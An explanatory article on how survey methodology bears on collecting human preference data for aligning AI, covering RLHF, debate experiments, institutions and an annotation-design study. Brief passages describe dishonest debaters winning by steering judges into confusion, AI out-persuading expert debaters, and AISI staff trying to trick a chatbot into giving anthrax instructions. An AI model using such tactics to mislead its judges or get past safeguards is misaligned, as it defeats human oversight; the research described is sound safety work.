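# How social scientists and machine-learning researchers work together on aligning AI with human values

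## Why would aligning AI with human values need survey research?

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably act in line with people's values as well as their instructions. Most work on it comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. But the data used for alignment consist largely of people's answers to questions, and social scientists have studied the errors in such answers for most of a century. Their work in survey methodology examines how sampling, question design and non-response affect the results.

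Developers ask people for their judgments because nobody has managed to write human values down as rules. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, take "human values" to mean, roughly, whatever leads a person to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. These values are hard to separate from facts about the world, and they vary between cultures and legal systems. Irving and Askell therefore treat alignment as a learning problem, in which developers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, fit a model to the answers, and train the AI system to score well according to that model. Companies that build language models use a version of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

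### From one comparison to a training signal

In an example from Eckman's *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2025), an annotator (a person whom a developer pays or recruits to label or compare texts) sees the query "What's the weather like?" and two answers. One says that it is 28°C and humid. The other gives the same facts in chattier words and adds that it feels sticky. The annotator has to read the conversation and both answers, then find and weigh the differences (*DxHF*, 2025), before choosing one. The resulting record, a type known as preference data, contains only the query, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

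A reward model is a second model, which developers train on preference data to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes a query x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). In the standard form, which *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)\right]$$

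Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between their scores into a predicted probability. Suppose the reward model initially scores the plain weather answer 1.0 and the chatty one 0.4. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that a person will choose the plain answer with probability 0.65. If the annotator chooses the plain answer, the loss is 0.44. If the annotator chooses the chatty one, the loss is 1.04, and training shifts the scores more strongly toward that choice. Once the reward model has learned from enough comparisons, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, without a person having to look at each one.

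If many annotators compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose the plain one, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores equals log(p/(1 − p)). An even split gives a gap of zero, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 1.39. The reward model therefore encodes the division of opinion among the annotators who answered. If the public is evenly divided on chattiness but four in five annotators dislike it, the language model will be terse, and collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same annotators will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. In practice, the relation is looser because reward models are rarely trained on many comparisons of the same pair and have to generalise across queries, but the error is in the same direction.

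### Who answers, and how

In the 1940s, survey researchers began building a framework for mistakes like this one, called total survey error. It divides the error in a survey result into errors of representation, which come from who answers, and errors of measurement, which come from how they answer. *The total survey error framework*, a section of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, also separates bias from variance. If a researcher ran the same survey 1,000 times, the variance would be how much the results scattered, and the bias would be how far their average was from the truth. Adding respondents reduces the variance but not necessarily the bias.

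To represent a population, a researcher needs a list that covers it (coverage), draws people from the list (sampling) and tries to get them to reply (non-response). The *Literary Digest* poll before the US presidential election of 1936 is the standard example of how a survey can get millions of replies and still be wrong. The magazine posted ballots to 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. It got 2.4 million back and forecast a win for Alf Landon, who lost to Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. There was no sampling error, since the magazine wrote to everyone on its list. According to Bit by Bit's *Representation*, people with telephones and cars were richer than other voters and leaned towards Landon, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballot. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* questions whether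 the reliance on telephone and car owners caused the wrong forecast.

Measurement errors can be just as large. Bit by Bit reports that Americans are much more willing to support spending on "aid for the poor" than on "welfare". In another experiment, about 60% of respondents blamed crime more on individuals when the question was asked one way, and about 60% blamed social conditions more when it was asked another way. Earlier questions also affect the answers to later ones. Many respondents save effort by settling for the first acceptable option, which survey researchers call satisficing.

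Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that labelling is much like a web survey and prone to the same errors. Most of the parallels below follow their account, but the example of the word "helpful" comes from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

| Source of error | Step in collecting preference data | What can go wrong |
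|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The developer picks a labelling platform | Most future users of the model never work there, so nobody asks them |
| Sampling | The developer admits some workers to the task, often after a quiz | The quiz may favour workers who already judge as its writers do |
| Non-response | Workers take the task or pass it over, and stop when they like | Those with strong feelings about the subject may be the ones who stay |
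| Wording | The instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer | One annotator reads this as informative, another as emotionally supportive |
| Order | The interface shows one item after another | A vicious post makes the next one look mild |
| Effort | The annotator reads two long answers and chooses | A tired annotator takes the first one that will do |

Labelling resembles a survey but has a different purpose. A survey estimates what share of a population has some trait, such as lacking health insurance, whereas labelling supplies examples from which a model learns to predict labels for new texts. Eckman and colleagues therefore say that a skewed judgement on one comparison matters less than a skew across all of them. Survey research also has no ready cure for unrepresentative annotators. It long relied on random samples, which *Modern Polling* describes as rare and possibly extinct because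 of non-response and the spread of cheaper kinds of sample. But survey researchers have experience in tracing an error to the step that caused it, and in weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that a sample matches a known population.

Random choices by careless annotators do not cancel out in a reward model. If 80% of people prefer the plain weather answer but 30% of annotators choose at random, the recorded share falls to 71% and the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Ghafouri and colleagues have evidence that this general kind of inconsistency changes results. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This does not establish which verdicts were right, and removing annotators also changes the mix of people. They accept that many comparisons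 are sound because one answer is plainly better, but they are concerned about contested questions of value, on which some people have no settled opinion to report.

### Irving and Askell's case for experiments on people

*AI safety needs social scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) predates most of this work and does not single out survey methodology. Its list of useful fields ranges from experimental psychology to law. In an accompanying summary, OpenAI mentioned a workshop at Stanford and a plan to hire social scientists. It also cited a wording effect, in which people judge the wrongness of an act differently when the question includes the word "morally". But the paper is mainly about questions that people would answer badly no matter how well they were worded.

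People judge quickly and with bias, including bias towards their own group. They may lack the knowledge to answer a question, such as whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, are too large for anyone to work through. The right answer can also depend on the community, as with how much a trustee in a trust game should return to the investor. Irving and Askell hold that a right answer still exists in such cases, which is the answer the person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

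Irving and Askell propose training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for different answers, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards only winning. For example, when asked where the judge should go on holiday, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can follow the point once a debater raises it. Irving and Askell hope that honesty is the winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie.

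Whether debate helps depends on the judge. Someone who drops a bias once it is exposed should reach better answers through debate than alone, but someone who likes to hear a bias confirmed should reach worse ones, because the AI systems will learn to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and does harm below it, but they did not know on which side people fall. Finding out requires observing people as they judge, not better algorithms. Because no AI system in 2019 could hold a real debate in ordinary language, they proposed having two people debate before a human judge, on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not.

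Irving and Askell's informal trials illustrate what such experiments can catch. In one, two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge, who could not see it, could check one pixel from each side. The honest debater usually won. The pair distrusted this result because a judge could expose the liar by demanding many details quickly, which might not work on a machine. In another trial, the debaters argued about theoretical computer science, and even the layperson present believed the liar, having misunderstood the question in a way the honest debater never noticed. Survey researchers test questionnaires in advance to find this kind of misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side.

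Irving and Askell had practical reasons for optimism. Most social scientists try to learn how people behave in ordinary life, but alignment researchers need the best judgments people can give, so they can train judges, select good ones and drop topics that people judge badly. It may also be enough to learn that one form of debate works better than another, since that result is more likely to hold for future systems than an absolute score. A clear failure would also be useful, because researchers would still have time to try something else.

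Their main worry was a false positive, an experiment that makes a method look sound when it is not. Human debaters may lie badly because they dislike lying or lack practice. Honest debaters would then have an advantage that disappears when a machine argues the dishonest side. Experimenters can also seldom check the answers to questions hard enough to be interesting, and findings about people debating people had to apply to AI systems that did not yet exist.

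Irving and Askell could not rule out that the work would take thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, each answering questions or judging debates about a thousand times, for a total of millions or even tens of millions of responses. They guessed at what might be needed without calculating it. Still, recruiting, training and checking that many people would effectively be a large survey operation, and here their general call for social scientists comes closest to a call for survey methodologists.

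Irving and Askell wanted people to stand in for AI debaters because machines could not debate, but now they can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical subjects that few of the human judges would know. By design, about half the judges started from a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The gain is real, but with two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not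 far above chance, and the 507 participants were divided among five experiments. These experiments no longer need human debaters, but it is still unsettled whether people judge well enough, which matters more now that AI can be more persuasive than elite debaters.

Developers might also hope to replace human judges with AI, but two studies of AI judges gave mixed results and covered only questions of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with simulated human profiles reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate made one AI judge more accurate and appeared to make another less accurate. Questions of value require measuring what people think, and Eckman and colleagues point out that models that learned from human answers can show many of the same response biases.

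### Borrowing, advising and joint projects

Machine-learning researchers who want help from survey research can get it in several ways, which differ in how much the social scientist decides.

Borrowing means using a questionnaire, dataset or technique that social scientists made for another purpose, and it doesn't require the two sides to meet. Survey researchers encourage much of this, and *Bit by Bit* recommends copying questions word for word from high-quality surveys. Problems arise when borrowers use an instrument without the conditions that made it work. For example, some machine-learning researchers have given opinion surveys to language models, but *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) doubts that questions designed for people yield equally meaningful answers from models. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a review focused on population health, reports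 that most of the machine-learning studies found in its initial searches used survey data but ignored the sampling design and weights.

An adviser comments on a design that someone else controls. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its acknowledgements list eight people from outside the company who discussed the approach and gave feedback on it. Readers cannot tell from the acknowledgements whether the advice changed how annotators worked. Eckman and colleagues want developers to disclose, with each dataset or model, whether social scientists took part in the labelling or advised on it.

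In a joint project, social scientists and machine-learning researchers design the study together, as well as sharing data or tools. Kern and colleagues (2023) did this in *Annotation Sensitivity*, where they varied the screens on which annotators labelled tweets and trained models on the resulting labels.

The difference matters because most of the errors in the table arise before labeling begins. Weighting can partly correct a skewed sample afterwards if someone recorded who the annotators were. But no later adjustment can recover how an annotator would have answered a clearer question, and a borrower or an adviser usually arrives too late, or has too little authority, to change the question.

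## Which institutions bring the two groups together?

To help write a project's questions rather than comment on them afterwards, social scientists need an employer or a grant that puts them on the project from the start. OpenAI tried to arrange this in 2019. Companies, a government, universities and non-profits have since set up something similar, though few of them focus on what people value.

### OpenAI's plan and what became of it

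Several OpenAI researchers helped to organise a workshop at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), a residential research centre at Stanford, before OpenAI announced the paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019. Three people from outside OpenAI led the workshop: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who was then a judge on California's Supreme Court; the political scientist Margaret Levi; and Federica Carugati. OpenAI's researchers continued to meet regularly with them to discuss social science and alignment.

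The company also said that it was starting the research itself and hiring social scientists to do it full time. Applicants needed experience in designing careful experiments but no background in machine learning, since people would play every part in the experiments. Irving and Askell admitted that they knew too little outside machine learning to say exactly which experiments to run. The recruits would therefore have had a say in what to study, which outside advisers seldom get.

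Much of the agenda concerned the judges of debates. Irving and Askell modelled this work on the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals, consistently for years. Even brief training in probability improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They wanted to know whether researchers can recognise a good judge without already knowing the right answers, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another.

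They also asked whether groups judge better than individuals. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, implies that groups can do better or worse, depending on how accurate their members are. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. That drops to about 25% if each person is right only 40% of the time. The theorem assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, but people who share a bias tend to make the same mistakes, so only an experiment can show how much a group adds.

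The debate experiments needed more work than occasional advice could provide. Each test needed a question with a known answer, a believable wrong answer, and debaters who knew the subject and could lie well about it. The experimenters also had to hide giveaways such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a lie. In one trial, OpenAI let the debaters take back moves to get the best possible transcript, and the debate took many hours.

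It is unclear how many social scientists OpenAI hired for this work, and such jobs appear to have been rare across the field. The CASBS meetings seem to have left no public record after 2019. Stanford later hosted a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety, which studies both AI systems and the institutions around them. According to Stanford HAI (2024), one of the hosts, co-organiser Seth Lazar argued that nobody can set goals such as "safety" well without understanding incentives and power as well as the technology. There is no sign that this workshop grew out of the CASBS group.

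At least some experiments of the planned kind took place. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of a podcast, attributes to Irving the finding that human debaters could win by steering the discussion into confusing territory until the judge picked the wrong answer. Irving and Askell had worried that human debaters would lie too badly to test the method. If the summary is accurate, some lied well enough to defeat it, which is the sort of early failure the experiments were meant to catch. But the summary is second-hand and doesn't give the number of debates or judges.

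Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where he became Chief Scientist. In 2026 he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit. That year 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, introduced him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. Resolution's plans still include debate but centre on mathematical theory and automating research.

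Askell also worked on debate at OpenAI, and on measuring human performance as a baseline for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic hires philosopher Amanda Askell to teach AI chatbot right from wrong*. She left in 2021 to join the group that founded Anthropic. Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, says she leads the team that shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and is the primary author of Claude's "constitution", in which Anthropic tells the model about its situation and what is important, hoping it will decide hard cases sensibly.

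The constitution differs greatly from the 2019 plan, which was to learn values from people's answers instead of writing them down. It is more than a list of rules because it includes reasons for the desired behaviour. But it has a primary author, so it depends much more on its writers' judgment than a model fitted to thousands of people's answers would. Survey methodologists have an obvious role in collecting those answers, but their role in writing a constitution is less obvious.

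### Teams inside companies

Anthropic also has a societal impacts team, founded by Deep Ganguli, a computational neuroscientist by training. The company employs the researchers and has the final say over what they study. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and then uses the findings to change the model. In March 2026, Anthropic advertised for a researcher to observe Claude's behaviour and then improve it in the model itself (*Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*). An outside researcher with enough data can observe Claude's behaviour but cannot change the model.

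For its largest study of opinion, the team invited Claude users to describe how they use AI, what they hope it will do and what they fear. Nearly 81,000 people took part, and Anthropic calls it the largest and most multilingual qualitative study of its kind. Participants may differ from the public because they all used Claude and chose to accept the invitation. This matters little if Anthropic wants to improve Claude for its users, but it matters more if the company treats the answers as evidence of what values AI should follow, since AI also affects people who don't use Claude.

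The team has also published an analysis of the values that Claude expresses in conversations. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, drew up rules for a model with the help of about 1,000 Americans.

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The Institute combines the team with two others, one that stress-tests models and one that studies economic effects. Anthropic describes the staff as machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and put its co-founder Jack Clark in charge. His position should help findings reach the people who train Claude, but it also means the Institute answers to the company it studies.

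The first recruits Anthropic named suggest an emphasis on law and economics. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, was to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, on leave from an economics chair at the University of Virginia, was to study how AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, was to connect the economic research with the training of models. None of these posts is for survey research. Still, one of the Institute's research areas, as Anthropic describes it, includes the "values" that advanced AI systems express and how societies will shape the systems' behaviour, and researchers cannot fully understand that influence without asking people.

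Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) is smaller, and its methods are closer to those of survey methodology. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher, founded it in 2022 within Microsoft Research in New York. Microsoft Research's *STAC* describes the centre's main concern as measuring the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems, and lists measurement theory from the social sciences among the fields the centre draws on. Measurement theory deals with how to turn an abstract concept, such as harm, into something researchers can count, and whether the count captures the concept. STAC also uses speech act theory, a branch of linguistics that studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or threatening. For example, counting threatening answers requires deciding what makes a sentence a threat.

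In February 2026 Microsoft Research listed eight members of STAC: Wallach, six applied scientists and a linguist. Their training is more varied than their job titles. Hannah Washington, one of the applied scientists, has a doctorate in theoretical linguistics and used to work on annotating data for language models, according to Microsoft's *Hannah Washington*. When Wallach advertised three posts in late 2025, she welcomed sociologists, lawyers and philosophers as well as people from machine learning.

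Microsoft employs STAC's members, and its products influence what they study. The centre describes research, product and policy as increasingly entwined, and says it has to advance research while the company is building the products. In July 2026, the centre's mission was still to find out how AI systems behave. The centre's mission does not include collecting the public's values, but its findings matter to anyone who does, because they also need to measure whether a model does what people want.

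### A government institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff are government employees, and the institute says its founders designed it like a start-up inside government. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, while Rosa Del Mar puts the whole staff at about 200. Its leaders include a scientist of human behaviour, the Oxford University cognitive neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, who is a research director.

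Most of the work nevertheless concerns dangerous capabilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains that when developers already agree on a threat and have defences against it, as with biological misuse, AISI can concentrate on breaking those defences. He considers loss of control over AI systems harder to study, because experts disagree about whether it is plausible, and alignment "subtler still". When AISI began its research on controlling AI systems, no developer had defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate some before they could attack them.

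AISI therefore bases its questions largely on what could go badly wrong, and less on what the public values. Its social science focuses more on how AI affects people, and its researchers have run large experiments on whether conversations with AI change people's political opinions. These experiments use survey techniques and need careful sampling, but they treat opinions as something AI may shift, whereas a study of alignment would treat them as something AI should respect.

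AISI also funds research elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported in early 2026 that AISI's Alignment Project had £27 million for about 60 projects. The researchers can also get computing power, as well as mentoring from AISI's scientists. AISI was still recruiting in June 2026, when its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* promised applicants direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. AISI has since had to replace Irving, and several members of its alignment team were also moving to Resolution.

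### University centres with public money

At a university, the social scientist is usually a professor or holds a research post, and the researchers choose their own questions within the terms of their grants. One example is the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which the city's two large universities run together. Eckman and two of MCML's principal investigators, the computational linguist Barbara Plank and the survey methodologist Frauke Kreuter, wrote a paper urging machine-learning researchers to learn from survey methodology. The centre files the paper under both natural language processing and computational social science. The authors presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where the audience includes researchers whose practice the paper aims to change.

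Kreuter was also on the team from Munich and Maryland that ran *Annotation Sensitivity*, the experiment that varied annotators' screens. No company had to approve the design. The researchers could recruit annotators, assign them to different screens, and train models small enough for a university to run. But they had no influence over how developers of large language models collect their own data.

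The German federal government and the state of Bavaria have funded MCML permanently since 2022. Such funding is rare in this field, but it does not make every post at the centre permanent. The terms may have changed since then.

In the United States, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) links the University of Maryland with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. It began in 2023 with a five-year, $20 million award from the National Science Foundation. The founders wanted the communities that AI systems affect to help design and govern them, not only to compare the systems' answers. The institute's status in late 2026 is unconfirmed, as is any joint work on the values used to train language models. If the original award has run as planned, it ends in 2028.

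### Non-profits that consult the public

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which has its own staff and runs consultations in which members of the public discuss or vote on how AI should behave. CIP designed its 2023 consultation with Anthropic, which then trained a model on the resulting rules, something CIP could not have done alone. CIP has also run its own international consultations. Its staffing and funding in late 2026 are unconfirmed.

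A non-profit of this kind needs a developer's cooperation for the public's answers to change a model. It can still publish a consultation that no developer wants to use, and the results may influence governments or the press. Huang later joined Anthropic's societal impacts team, which made her a colleague of the people who train its models.

### Access, independence and length of funding

| Form | Access to models | Independence | Length of funding |
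|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | The company's own models, with usage data and a route into training | The employer has the final say over topics and staff | For as long as the company wants the team |
| Government institute | Other people's models, sometimes before release, through work with developers | Separate from the companies but answerable to ministers | Set by government budgets |
| University centre | Open models and whatever companies choose to share | Researchers choose their topics within the terms of the grant | Permanent at MCML, five years at TRAILS |
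| Non-profit | Usually through a partner company | Its own choice of topics, but dependent on donors and partners | Mostly grants and single projects |

How much access a team needs depends on what it wants to find out. To learn whether the wording of an instruction changes people's answers, researchers need annotators and a good study design, and they can test the effect on a model anyone can download. They need a developer only to learn whether the same thing happens in the data behind a commercial model, or to change how the developer collects that data. So it makes sense that university researchers have done some of the most careful work on how to question people, although companies have far more money and far better models.

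Irving came round to a similar view of alignment research in general. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, because they had the models and the scale, but in *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do in a company, such as work that requires training at full scale or complete access to a model's inner workings. But people in a company easily come to see this as the research that matters most. He blames the companies' narrow range of strategies partly on their natural advantage in such work, and partly on culture and "a dose of groupthink". Irving has since founded an independent organisation, so he has a stake in the argument, but he has also worked in two of the companies he criticises.

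Companies can narrow the gap in access without sharing their models. In a pilot, Anthropic gave external researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude, which they could not otherwise study. But researchers can use aggregates to study only questions that fit the categories already chosen, and a survey methodologist would want to know how Anthropic chose them. The data are also weak evidence of what people think a model ought to do, because they show what people do with it.

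No type of institution is wholly independent. AISI does not work for the AI companies, but The Star describes it as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google, and the backers of its Alignment Project include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, defended the company's support by saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". People disagree about whether company money compromises such teams. Ministers can also change a government institute's priorities, but working close to them gives its researchers influence that university researchers lack. Within days of arriving at AISI, Irving was helping to word the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

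Most of these bodies are too new to show how long their funding will last. STAC dates from 2022, and AISI and TRAILS from 2023. A study that asks the same people about their values every few years, as good social surveys do, could easily outlast a five-year award or a company's interest in the subject. In theory, MCML is the best placed to run such a study, but it would have to find a developer willing to use the results, and the developer's models would probably change several times between survey rounds.

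## How does the way people are questioned change the model trained on their answers?

People answer differently when asked whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should allow them, although both questions are about the same policy. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades and find that they change answers about opinions more than answers about facts. But they had no reason to study whether the effects persist in a model trained on the answers. Because a model trains on thousands of labels, the effects of the labeling screen's design might average out, or the model might learn them.

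### Five screens for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested this on tweets. They took 3,000 English-language tweets from a collection of 25,000 that other researchers had labelled years before, including some on which the earlier annotators had agreed and some on which they had disagreed. They then set the old labels aside because they had no reason to think them more correct than new ones. In November and December 2022, they recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdworking platform Prolific and randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs.

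All annotators read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to insult or humiliate its members, and offensive language as language that some people find highly offensive but falls short of hate speech. A tweet could contain both. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and in every design three annotators labelled each tweet.

| Design | What the annotators saw | Marked as offensive | Marked as hate speech |
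|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, offering hate speech, offensive language and neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All the tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All the tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

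Annotators were randomly assigned to screens and saw the same tweets and definitions, so the differences come from the screens. Annotators in design D marked a quarter more tweets as hate speech than those in design A. Design A had the lowest rates for both categories, and Kern and colleagues suspect that most developers use it because it takes the fewest clicks. In designs D and E, annotators marked each category more often when it came in their first pass through the tweets than in their second.

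The team also compared the majority verdict on each tweet between designs, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These values are low, but the different screens explain only part of the disagreement. Each panel had just three people, so a second panel using the same screen would also have disagreed with the first on some tweets. No design had a second panel to measure this, so the percentages in the table are better evidence of a design effect than the agreement between verdicts.

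### What the models learned

For each design, the team trained separate models to detect hate speech and offensive language. They used BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters that researchers often adapt for classifying texts. The team trained the models on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750, averaging the results over ten training runs to reduce the influence of chance. The main score was balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. It is the average of the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that a model predicts correctly.

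When the models were tested on labels from all five designs together, their accuracy ranged from 77.2% (design A) to 80.2% (design C) for offensive language and from 68.1% (design C) to 70.4% (design B) for hate speech. Design C produced the best model for one category and the worst for the other, and Kern and colleagues concluded that no design was clearly superior. The following year, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cited the experiment as evidence that two screens produce better models than one. The comparison of B with A mostly supports them, since B's models were 2.0 points more accurate on offensive language and 1.4 points more accurate on hate speech. But A's hate speech model scored very slightly higher on a measure of how well a model ranks hateful tweets above others.

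Nobody knows which tweets really contain hate speech, so a model's prediction counts as correct when it matches an annotator's label, and that annotator also used one of the five screens. The same models scored differently depending on whose labels the team tested them against. On the ranking measure, the screen used to collect the test labels made more difference than the screen used to collect the training labels. A benchmark score therefore partly reflects how the benchmark's makers laid out their questions.

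The models did not each do best on labels from their own design, which is evidence against the view that each design taught its model a different idea of hate speech. Their predictions for hate speech also agreed with one another much better than the majority verdicts had, with alphas between 0.75 and 0.84. Training evidently smoothed out much of the disagreement between individual annotators.

Training can't average out a bias that most of the labels share, though, and the predictions for offensive language are a clear example. The models trained on designs B, C, D and E agreed closely with one another, with alphas between 0.86 and 0.90. The model trained on design A, the single-screen design, agreed with them less, with alphas between 0.68 and 0.75. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the design of a screen can change what a model does, and it is easy to miss because the accuracy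 scores are only three points apart.

It is unclear how far this applies to the models of 2026. BERT is tiny by current standards, and sorting tweets is simpler than choosing between two long answers. A large language model is trained on a lot of text about hate speech before it is trained on any labels, so the labels might influence it less. But developers now collect human feedback largely on matters of opinion, where survey research predicts stronger effects. The annotators also all lived in the United States, and question design affects survey answers differently across cultures.

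### Satisficing, order and fatigue

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps, which Eckman, Plank and Kreuter apply to labelling. A person has to understand the question, search memory for relevant information, form a judgment from it, and fit that judgment to the available options. This takes effort, and many people satisfice, which means they settle for an answer that is good enough. Eye-tracking studies show that people asked to tick every option that applies do not read all the options. Survey researchers get better data by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option.

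Design A was a tick-all-that-apply question, so its low rates could be due to satisficing, where an annotator ticks one box, feels finished and moves on. But the hate speech button came first in the list, so taking the first acceptable option should have raised the hate speech rate, and that rate was also lowest in design A. Kern and colleagues offer another explanation, distinction bias, in which seeing two categories side by side makes people dwell on the difference between them. Their data can't separate the two explanations, and they regret not including a sixth design with the buttons in the opposite order.

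The higher rates of hate speech in designs B to E are not necessarily more accurate. Yes-or-no questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question is. Some of the extra hate speech labels in those designs may mark hate speech that satisficing annotators overlooked in design A, and others may come from acquiescence.

The order of questions about a single tweet can change how annotators label it. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from 2022, in which annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. The order of the tweets also has an effect. An extremely hateful post can make the next one look mild, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In the opposite effect, assimilation, one bad example makes its neighbours look worse, as when one corrupt politician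 lowers people's opinion of other politicians.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), found signs in three existing datasets that annotators' judgments of one item affect their judgments of the next. Annotators were more likely to repeat a label in some cases and less likely in others, and a poor item could push the next rating up or down. The effect is hard to correct afterwards because its direction isn't known in advance.

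In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that annotators flagged a tweet less often the later it appeared in a session. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, since people take more shortcuts as surveys get longer, and it would also fit the lower rates on the second pass in designs D and E. But annotators may also have become used to abusive tweets after reading dozens of them, and the experiment could not test what caused the decline. The cause matters in practice because shorter sessions would help tired annotators but might not help those whose standards shifted after the first few tweets.

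Survey respondents sometimes take deliberate shortcuts, such as learning to say "no" when a "yes" brings up further questions. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting. Annotators can have a similar incentive. To save time, developers often show them an answer filled in by an AI system and ask whether it is correct. In an example from Eckman, annotators see a table of a company's emissions and a figure that the AI has read from it. In one version, those who reject the figure have to type in the right one, so agreeing is less work. Her group compared versions with and without this requirement, and annotators who liked AI with those who did not. In a 2025 working paper, they reported that pre-filled answers can bias the results.

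### What Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter used this research to advise developers to write questions that someone with eight years of schooling can read, and to include definitions in the question, since respondents rarely click on a link to find them. Kern and colleagues let their annotators reopen the definitions at any time, though few may have done so. Survey organisations often spend weeks or months testing a questionnaire until most people understand it in the same way, then try it on a small group before the full launch. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend the same for labelling instructions.

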